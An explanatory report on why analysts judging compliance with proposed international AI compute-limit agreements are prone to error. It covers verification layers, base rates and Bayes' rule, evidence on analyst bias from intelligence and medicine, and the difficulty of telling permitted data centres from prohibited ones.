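# Why judgments of compliance with AI agreements are prone to error

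## What a compliance judgment is and what AI agreements would ask analysts to judge

A compliance judgment is one party's conclusion, based on evidence, about whether another party has kept an agreement. Governments have made such judgments about missiles, chemical plants and nuclear reactors for decades, but artificial intelligence (AI) would be a new subject for them. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the size of the AI systems anyone may build, and a state that signed one would want to know whether the other signatories were complying.

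The evidence for judging compliance with an AI agreement would be incomplete. The other side decides what to disclose, inspectors can enter only some buildings, and a state that cheats tries to look compliant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. These mechanisms provide more evidence, but an analyst still has to interpret it.

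### Four steps and two errors

Suppose that two states have agreed to limit the size of their AI systems, and that a satellite photograph shows new cooling equipment on a warehouse roof in one of them. An analyst in the other state has four steps to get through before she can report a deliberate violation:

1. Observe a signal. The photograph shows equipment that was not there in the spring.
2. Infer the activity behind it. Cooling on that scale suggests thousands of computer chips, which might be building an AI system, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI.
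3. Apply the rule. If the chips are building an AI system, the analyst has to decide whether it is large enough to count and whether the wording of the agreement covers this sort of work.
4. Decide whether the breach was deliberate. The government may have ordered the work, a company may have acted without telling the government, or an engineer may have miscounted.

Uncertainty accumulates across the four steps. If an analyst has a 90% chance of getting each step right, and these chances are independent, the chance of getting all four right is only about 66%.

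Analysts can sometimes apply the rule without seeing the prohibited activity itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a party might refuse to cooperate with inspectors. The agreement can define refusal as a breach, and the other parties can presume that it conceals a larger one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Intent matters because a miscount calls for a correction, while a plan to cheat may end the agreement.

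A *false alarm* is a judgment that a violation occurred when none did, and a *missed violation* is a judgment that a party complied when it did not. If the chips in the warehouse are only used to answer customers' questions, accusing the party of using them for a violation is a false alarm. If a violation is happening underground, or across ten sites that are each too small to attract attention, an analyst who finds nothing wrong at the warehouse and reports compliance has missed it. Demanding more proof before making an accusation reduces false alarms, but it also increases missed violations unless the evidence improves.

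### Training runs, compute and chips

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers set these numbers through a *training run*, a long computation that, for the largest models, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Serving* means running the finished model for users. (Engineers call this "inference", which is easily confused with the inferences that analysts make.) The same chips can often be used for both training and serving.

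*Compute* is the calculation that either job uses. The usual measure is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. The totals are enormous, so people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Chips differ in speed, so measuring a quantity of chips also requires a common unit. An *H100-equivalent* is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents may have fewer than 10,000 chips if they are faster than the H100, or more if they are slower.

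A rough calculation connects the two units. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours. Ten thousand H100s would finish in 29 days, and one thousand would need nine or ten months. More efficient software or lower numerical precision would shorten both times.

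### An example agreement and the proposals it resembles

This report uses a simple, invented *example agreement*, in which two states ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP and monitor 1,000 large data centres that they have declared. *Declared facilities* are the data centres that a party has reported under the agreement, and *undeclared facilities* are those it has not reported.

Real proposals have a similar shape. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting work towards superintelligence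 (AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

Their cap is a tenth of the one in the example agreement. They estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A new training run of either size would break their agreement but comply with the example agreement. They chose a low cap because, they concede, nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system. Baker and colleagues also stress that a limit on compute is only a proxy for a limit on danger, since a party that could prove a model stayed below some number of operations would still need a separate analysis to show that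 the number addressed the risk. An analyst who correctly finds that a party complied could therefore still be wrong to conclude that its model is safe.

Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the rate assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The example agreement has no such rule, so its analysts would have to worry more about undeclared facilities.

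The proposals differ more in what they would control than in how they would look for violations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellite surveillance and five include protections for whistleblowers. They sort the measures by three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, making sure that new chips enter monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that are hidden. The eight proposals focus most on the first task.

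### How the monitoring would work

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed account of the evidence an analyst might have. Their working paper draws on the existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and covers uses of thousands of chips over several months. Inspectors would need to confirm that declared models came from the declared training, that those models have the properties claimed for them, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that no large collection of chips is hidden elsewhere. The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification for these purposes.

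| Layer | What analysts would receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Logs of what the chips have run | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of a site's total computation | Analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
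| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Results depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties find it hard to check |

The technical layers provide evidence for a procedure that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done. Verifiers test the register, for instance by re-running a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then argues that the chip-hours left unverified are too few for a violation. For example, a declared site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours available in a year. A prohibited run under the example agreement needs about 7 million of them, or 8%, so verified work and confirmed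 idle time must account for more than 92% of the chip-hours before an analyst can rule out a run carried out entirely at that site. Developers can also spread one run over several sites, in which case the analyst has to add up the unverified chip-hours at all of them.

Little of this equipment is ready. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research, though they thought physical access for inspectors could often substitute for the missing technology. Baker and colleagues similarly expected in 2025 that states could circumvent the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research made substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work needed relatively little preparation. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely on inspectors, informants and spies, whose evidence takes more interpretation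 than a tamper-proof log.

### What governments have agreed so far

As of late November 2026, no AI agreement appears to have a working verification system. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, as a summit in Washington ended, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

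Neither arrangement limits what anyone may build. The channel could eventually include a duty to notify, which a state could violate. Before that, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. In the second week of November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the governments were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

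Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of these or of when negotiations would start. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called in general terms for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI. Public accounts of that month do not show whether the Dialogue held its promised exchange, and they describe no commitment that either side could check.

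The most specific result concerns weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An analyst applying the four steps to this understanding would have little to observe, because a decision inside a command post may leave no trace outside it. Even if she learned that an officer had approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds, she could not judge compliance, because the governments have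 not settled how much participation counts as being "involved" or which operations count as major.

Because there is no AI agreement to study, evidence on how well analysts would judge compliance with one has to come from detection experiments, disputes over chips and models, older arms control, and decision theory.

### The errors analysts are known to make

Much of the vocabulary for these mistakes comes from two books: *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) by Richards Heuer, who spent his career at the CIA, and *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Four errors matter most here. Analysts neglect the *base rate*, which is how often violations occur among the cases examined. They look for evidence that confirms what they already believe and explain away the rest. They assume that a rival thinks as they do, so a choice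 that would be strange in their own country looks suspicious when the rival makes it. They also treat missing evidence as proof, either that no violation occurred or that the rival hid one well.

Scher and colleagues expect something close to the last of these from the start. They write that if states merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some, which could undermine the whole agreement. That suspicion might be correct, and an inspection that finds nothing does little to dispel it.

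Arms control analysts have long had to guard against all four errors, but much of what they judged was large, physical and countable. With AI development, they would have no record of past violations to learn from, and permitted work can look like prohibited work. They would have to infer most training runs without seeing them. The technology changes quickly, few analysts understand it, and many of the people who do work for companies with money at stake. Analysts would have one advantage, because advanced AI chips come from a very narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a single company makes the necessary extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and three make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would therefore at least know where to start counting. The claim to test is that AI makes errors of judgment more likely than earlier arms control did, despite this advantage.

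## Judging without a record of past violations

An alarm at a data centre is hard to interpret without knowing how often data centres break the agreement. The alarm is probably true if violations are common, but probably false if they are very rare, because any instrument makes occasional mistakes. Engineers can test the instrument before an agreement starts, but they can't count violations until it is in force.

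### What one alarm is worth

Suppose monitors under the example agreement apply a test to all 1,000 declared data centres. The test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. (Both rates are invented, and real ones could be much worse.) If 1% of the sites are violators, the test flags nine of the ten violators and about 50 of the 990 compliant sites. Only nine of the 59 flagged sites, or 15%, are violators.

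Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the same answer for a single site. In its odds form it reads:

odds of a violation after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

If 1% of sites violate (the base rate), the odds of a violation before the alarm are 1 to 99. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a violation than if there was none. Here the probability of an alarm is 90% if there was a violation and 5% if there was none, so the ratio is 90/5, or 18. Multiplying the earlier odds by 18 gives 18 to 99, which is a probability of 18/117, or about 15%.

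| Base rate | Violating sites | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

The test is equally accurate in every row, but an alarm is almost certainly false at the lowest base rate and probably true at the highest. The base rate also matters for the sites that pass. If 10% of sites are violating, the test misses ten of them, and about one in 87 of the sites it clears is a violator. If 0.1% are violating, about one in 9,500 of the cleared sites is a violator.

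### Estimating the chance of something that has not happened

Doctors can often take the base rate of a disease from counts of how many people have it. *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* points out that the choice of a starting probability causes little controversy when such counts exist. An AI agreement would start with no counts of violations, but statisticians have rules for estimating the chance of an event that nobody has yet observed.

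The best known is the *rule of succession*, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n cases that include k violations, the estimated chance that the next case is a violation is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The formula follows from treating every base rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely at the outset. After ten cases without a violation, it gives 1/12, or about 8%. The twentieth-century statistician Harold Jeffreys preferred a starting assumption, the *Jeffreys prior*, that puts more weight on base rates close to 0 and 100%. His version is (k + ½)/(n + 1), which gives 4.5% after the same ten cases.

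An analyst cannot tell from ten clean cases which starting assumption is better, but the choice can change the conclusion. If the test described above flags the eleventh site, an analyst who uses Laplace's rule should think a violation 62% likely, while one who uses the Jeffreys prior should put it at 46%. They would disagree about whether the site was probably violating only because they started from different assumptions.

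Ten clean cases are also weak evidence. Even if 10% of sites were violating, ten sites in a row would be clean about 35% of the time. Before any cases have been observed, both formulas put the chance of a violation at 50%, which would make the first alarm 95% likely to be true.

More data would bring the two estimates closer together, but an analyst would still have to know that the past cases were free of violations. If monitors missed a violation in one of the ten cases, the estimates are too low. She also has to decide what counts as a case (a site, a state or a year) and assume that the next case will resemble the earlier ones. A government might comply for ten years because it had little to gain from cheating, then cheat in the eleventh because a rival was pulling ahead.

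### Borrowing a base rate from older treaties

The other way to supply the number is to choose a *reference class*, a set of past cases that seem similar enough to count. Arms control is the obvious place to look. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how well nuclear agreements had detected violations. Seven states are known to have pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear members: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. Roughly 185 states, all but ten of the world's total, have promised not to acquire the weapons, so the rate is about 4%.

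Other classes give very different figures. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow had extensive verification: the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, and START I and New START, which limited long-range nuclear forces. Baker finds one allegation of serious, secret non-compliance among them, the US accusation that Russia developed a missile prohibited by the INF Treaty. That is one in six if each party to each treaty counts as a case. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. For an agreement between two rival great powers, the closest class might be the two superpowers that joined that convention, one of which violated it.

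Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, faced the same difficulty when they needed a yearly rate of secret nuclear programmes to model a race between technologies that hide such programmes and technologies that find them. Four came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, from which they derived a rate of 0.11 a year. The rate falls to 0.06 without the two that began before 1991. They settled on 0.05, which is also the rate if each of about ten technically advanced states has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year. That 0.5% is a guess, as they more or less acknowledge by calling the overall figure "conservative but defensible".

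These rates also count different things. Allison and Herzog estimate attempts per year in the whole world, while Baker's seven states are a total over about five decades. An analyst assessing an alarm needs to know the chance that this particular site is violating. If she applies the 4% from the Non-Proliferation Treaty directly to the site, the alarm is about 43% likely to be true. But a government that decides to cheat may need only one site. If each of the two states has a 4% chance of cheating, and a cheating state would use only one of its 500 declared data centres, the base rate per site is 0.008% and the alarm has about one chance in 700 of being true.

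Counting alarms across the whole country would not solve this problem for the monitors. With 500 compliant sites, they would expect about 25 false alarms, give or take five, and replacing one compliant site with a violator would raise the expected number by less than one.

### Why the record of violations is incomplete

Every figure so far counts only violations that somebody found, so a base rate calculated from them is too low by an unknown amount. Four discoveries imply four or five attempts if monitors and spies catch 90% of secret programmes, but 16 if they catch a quarter. To correct the base rate, analysts need to know the probability of detection, but they estimate it largely from known cases.

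Allison and Herzog take 90% as their benchmark for detection. The figure comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and uses it as a target for detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material. Baker's history suggests that 90% would have been far too high for secret facilities in the agency's early decades. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built such facilities under the basic form of IAEA inspection without the agency noticing. Part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

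The discovery of these violations depended heavily on luck. The world learned the extent of Iraq's programme because Iraq lost a war in 1991. According to Wasil and colleagues, an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's programme in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. A violator that avoids military defeat and whose scientists don't defect may never appear in the data.

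Baker is more positive about the mature systems. He finds no known major failure in the strongest version of each type of nuclear verification: IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol (an agreement that gives inspectors wider access), the three treaties between Washington and Moscow with extensive verification, and the global sensor network that listens for nuclear tests. The sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. He also makes clear that the systems have had little to catch, with at most a few known attempts at serious violations under any of them. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while the Additional Protocol applied to it. By Laplace's rule, a system that has faced three attempts and caught all three still has a 20% chance of missing the next.

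There are two reasons to think few nuclear secrets remain hidden. Baker observes that states want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which work only if others know about the weapons. Secrets also tend to come out when governments change, as happened in South Africa and Brazil. Both reasons seem weaker for AI. A state could use a prohibited model to design weapons or break into computer networks without telling anyone that the model existed, and if it deleted the model, a later government would have nothing like a dismantled reactor to reveal. A company selling access to a model would have to reveal that the model existed, but it could lie about how much compute the training took.

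Some cases in the record can't be classified as either compliance or violation. Baker describes the evidence as mixed on whether a member of the Partial Test Ban Treaty carried out the Vela incident, a possible nuclear test in 1979. At the end of its evaluation for 2021, the IAEA was still assessing whether undeclared nuclear activities existed in 60 of the 132 states where it had its strongest powers. It would be arbitrary to count all 60 as compliant, which would make the record look cleaner than it is, or to count them all as suspects.

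The base rate of cheating also depends on the monitoring. Governments cheat less when they expect to be caught, so a rate from a treaty with strong inspections will be too low for one with weak inspections. In Allison and Herzog's model, the yearly rate of attempted violations can rise as much as fourfold, from 0.05 to 0.20, once the technologies for hiding violations have clearly overtaken those for finding them. They chose the fourfold limit because it seemed plausible and have no precedent for it. But the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, so even a complete and accurate record of violations under one agreement would not transfer directly to another.

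### How people use base rates when they have them

People often ignore a base rate even when it is reliable. *Why Does Rubin's Vase Differ Radically From Optical Illusions?* describes a question about a hit-and-run accident that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used to demonstrate this. Blue taxis make up 15% of a city's taxis, and the rest are green. A witness says that the taxi in the accident was blue, and a court finds that he is right 80% of the time in similar conditions. Most people put the chance that the taxi was blue at 80%. But the witness is four times as likely to say "blue" if the taxi was blue (80%) as if it was green (20%). Multiplying the initial odds of 15 to 85 by this likelihood ratio gives odds of 60 to 85, or a probability of 41%. *Too much or too little information* reports a study in which 168 people answered questions of this kind. Of these, 53 took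 no account of Bayes' rule and only eight used it correctly.

Medical training does not prevent the mistake. In a 1978 experiment described in NEJM's *“Numbers Traps” in Clinical Practice*, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students, residents and senior physicians at Harvard how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. If the test catches everyone who is ill, there is one true positive for every 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. According to *If doctors don't understand health statistics* (2021), 82% of those asked got it wrong.

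Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014) asked the question again a generation later in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*. Greenspun (2015) quotes their results in a post with the same title: of 61 respondents, 14 gave the right answer and 27 said 95%. That answer would be correct if half the people tested were ill. An analyst who reasons the same way about a data centre assumes, probably without noticing, that half of all data centres are violating the agreement.

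In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) gave a similar test to 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. The analysts read a fictional problem about a captured man who belonged to one of four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population: 5% for the Acanda, 20% for the Bango, 30% for the Conda and 45% for the Dengo. They also had 12 clues, such as the man's age and language, and knew how common each was in every tribe. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had just learned the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a standard technique in which analysts list every explanation and score each piece of evidence against each one.

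Only three of the 25 trained analysts used the base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 without the training. The technique does not mention base rates, so it did not prompt analysts to look at them. The right answer was the Conda, with a probability of 46%. Nine of the trained analysts and eight of the others chose it. Anyone who weighed all the clues perfectly but ignored the size of the tribes would have chosen the Acanda, giving it a probability of about 36% when the true figure was 8%.

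Neither group estimated exact probabilities accurately. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, report that the same analysts' estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points with the technique and 21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33. The participants had only 14 months' experience on average, and the task involved imaginary tribes. But real cases are messier, and Dhami and colleagues see no reason why analysts would do better on them.

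Neglect of base rates may not fully explain such errors. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, argues that people often confuse two probabilities, such as the chance of an alarm if there is a violation and the chance of a violation if there is an alarm. He gave 43 Canadian trainees problems in which two groups were equally common, so that ignoring the base rate would not make their answers wrong. Their estimates for the two groups should have added up to 100%, but before any instruction the average total was 91%.

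Two findings suggest that people neglect base rates less outside the laboratory. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* reports that people pay considerably more attention to base rates when they watch or carry out the random sampling themselves. *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* followed 87 family doctors and their real patients, and found that what doctors expected before a test strongly influenced how they interpreted an abnormal result. Doctors seem to use a base rate when it comes from their own experience.

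An analyst of an AI agreement would have no such experience. The participants in all these experiments were also given the correct base rate, whether or not they used it, but nobody could give it to her. She would probably rely instead on her general view of the other country. One analyst may think that 0.1% of its data centres are violating the agreement, and another that 10% are. If both apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same alarm, the first will conclude that it is 2% likely to be true and the second that it is 67% likely.

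### When more evidence makes up for a missing base rate

Enough good evidence can make the starting estimate matter much less. Suppose a second test with the same error rates also flags the site, and its errors are independent of the first test's. The likelihood ratios multiply. At a base rate of 1%, the odds go from 18:99 to 324:99, and the probability of a violation rises from 15% to 77%. A third such alarm would raise it to 98%. An analyst who started from 0.1% would reach 85% after three alarms, so people with very different initial suspicions would largely agree.

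The calculation depends on the tests being independent, which in practice means they must have different innocent explanations. Suppose the first alarm comes from a power meter and the second from a satellite that measures heat. A data centre that has started serving a popular model will use more electricity, and nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. If 90% of the compliant sites that set off the meter also set off the satellite, the second alarm is as probable at those sites as at violating ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a violation stays at 15%. If only half of those compliant sites also set off the satellite, the probability rises to 25%.

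Separate sources of information can therefore look more independent than they are. Besides their six main layers, Baker and colleagues list security cameras, checks of building plans, news reports, social media posts, and records from companies that supply data centres. A supplier's invoice for cooling equipment and a photograph of the equipment come from different places, but an ordinary commercial expansion would produce both. Scher and Thiergart warn that the methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other underground structures. Two of those methods could both flag the same railway tunnel as a possible data centre. An employee's report of a secret training run adds more, because a new tunnel or a busy month would not normally cause it, but the report could still be false, for example because the employee has a grudge.

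Adding tests can also mislead analysts who pay attention only to the ones that go off. With six independent tests that each wrongly flag 5% of compliant sites, 26% of compliant sites will set off at least one. The family doctors in the study of laboratory results ordered about ten tests per patient, and 64% of the patients with results had at least one abnormal result, although the doctors had often thought disease unlikely beforehand. Clean results are evidence too. If each of the six tests would catch 90% of violators, one alarm and five clean results point overwhelmingly towards compliance. An analyst who reports only the alarm would make that evidence of compliance look like evidence of a violation.

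A single piece of evidence can still be decisive if it has almost no innocent explanation. Acting on tips that came partly from governments, IAEA inspectors took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found uranium particles of human origin at all three, which Iran struggled to explain. Evidence of that quality makes the base rate nearly irrelevant. To bring an analyst from 1% to 90%, it needs a likelihood ratio of about 900. A test that catches 90% of violators reaches that figure only if it wrongly flags no more than one compliant site in 1,000. (How certain a government should be before it accuses anyone is a separate question.)

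It is unclear whether AI monitoring would produce anything comparable. Governments rarely have a peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, as Baker notes, so finding a hidden one is strong evidence of a violation. Companies and armed forces, however, have many lawful reasons to keep a data centre secret. The error rates of AI monitoring are also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that the case that monitors could detect hidden sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis, and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. An analyst who does not know how often a test is wrong does not know its likelihood ratio, and she cannot work it out from further alarms alone.

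### Whether earlier agreements had a record to start from

Early nuclear and biological agreements had no record of past violations either. When negotiators designed the IAEA's basic inspections around 1970, they concentrated on declared facilities. Baker reports that experts have since suggested several reasons for this, though usually with little evidence. They suggest that negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret facilities, thought most states could not master the whole process of making nuclear material, considered wider inspections politically impossible, and had no good method for finding hidden sites.

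For about two decades, experience seemed to support them. Until Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991, no member state was known to have got far with one. An analyst who applied Laplace's rule to 20 years without a known serious violation would have put the chance of one in the next year at 1 in 22, or 4.5%. But some of those years did include violations that had not been detected, and the estimate would have been lowest just as Iraq was approaching a bomb.

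The Biological Weapons Convention had no formal inspections that could have created a record of violations. Wasil and colleagues describe a system that relied on states to report on themselves and consult one another about suspicions. These procedures were so unlikely to find a violation that decades without a proven one would have been almost no evidence of compliance.

The lack of a record is therefore a problem for any new agreement, and it does not by itself make compliance harder to judge for AI than it was for nuclear weapons in 1970. Nuclear inspectors could build a record gradually because, as Baker points out, all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections covered research reactors before they covered every nuclear facility in a country, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. A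 modest AI agreement could start a record in the same way, by showing how often instruments raise false alarms at sites that turn out to be compliant. That would help most with the likelihood ratio, since false alarms are plentiful and violations may be rare. However, nuclear inspectors had time to build their record, because uranium behaved the same way in 1991 as it had in 1970. A record from one generation of AI chips and training methods might be out of date before it was long enough to use.

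## When permitted and prohibited work look alike

A test for violations works well only if permitted work seldom produces the same evidence as violations do. Missile silos are easy to recognise from above because little else looks like them. But a fermenter, an industrial tank for growing microbes, can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector standing next to it may not be able to tell which.

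Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes this comparison and two terms that explain it from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low. If integration is high, a close look also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement, so governments are reluctant to let inspectors in. Biotechnology presents both problems, unlike silos.

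How easily permitted work can be told apart from prohibited work can change over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and long-range missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, and the United States would not agree to a missile freeze without inspectors at both kinds of facility. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American analysts could tell them apart without inspections.

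Negotiators sometimes give up on banning activities they cannot distinguish from innocent events. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

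Daley places the computing behind advanced AI "uneasily between the cases" of the silo and the fermenter. A cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial installation that needs power, cooling and parts from a few suppliers. But the same cluster may handle permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, notes that companies may use one data centre to experiment on, train and deploy models. An inspector checking whether a training run had stayed below a limit might ask for chip inventories and network traffic. She could also learn from them how fast the state can mobilise its computing power and which sites support its security services.

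Daley expects this to start a vicious circle in which fear of spying limits the data available, the missing data leaves doubt about compliance, and the doubt leads to demands for more access. Analysts might therefore have to judge compliance on less evidence than the technology could provide.

In the example agreement, a purely civilian company can commit a violation, so the analyst has to distinguish prohibited work from permitted work, whoever does it. The difficulty depends on what she is trying to tell apart. Her easiest task, finding a large data centre, is much like counting silos.

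### A data centre or an ordinary building

An AI data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and much of its cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the cooling changes as a site gets smaller.

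| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling | What has similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Tall arrays of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings |

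A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. An array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore suspicious. Such arrays are probably even rarer than 3%, since that figure includes buildings up to nine times the size.

Only about 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, but that is still 30,000 buildings to check in every million, most of them with an obvious innocent explanation. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and uses the same kind of air conditioning as 43% of commercial buildings.

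Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody were hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Their evidence for the cut-off comes mainly from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW but none below. The sample included only four of these smaller sites, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the test gives little idea of where between 3.2 and 10 MW recognition starts to fail.

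Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. An analyst needs that rate to judge how likely a flagged building is to be a data centre. If the classifier wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, so even this low error rate could produce more false leads than real sites.

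Recognising a data centre in a photograph is also easier than knowing which photograph to examine. Epoch AI finds candidate sites partly through news reports, permits and existing databases. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes its warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any of these. These include sites of up to 100 MW, far larger than any that Clymer's classifier missed, and Epoch AI thinks they could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's catalogue covers sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though Epoch AI looked only for large facilities. It could name the owners of 15.7 million of the chips, so analysts know who owns most of the chips but not where they are.

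Electricity records offer another way to search for data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten treat electricity records and aerial images as independent evidence, so a site that looks suspicious in both stands out more. This helps rule out a smelter, which uses a lot of power but doesn't look like a data centre. It helps less with a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary cloud data centre, because the same computers that use the power also need the cooling equipment seen in aerial images.

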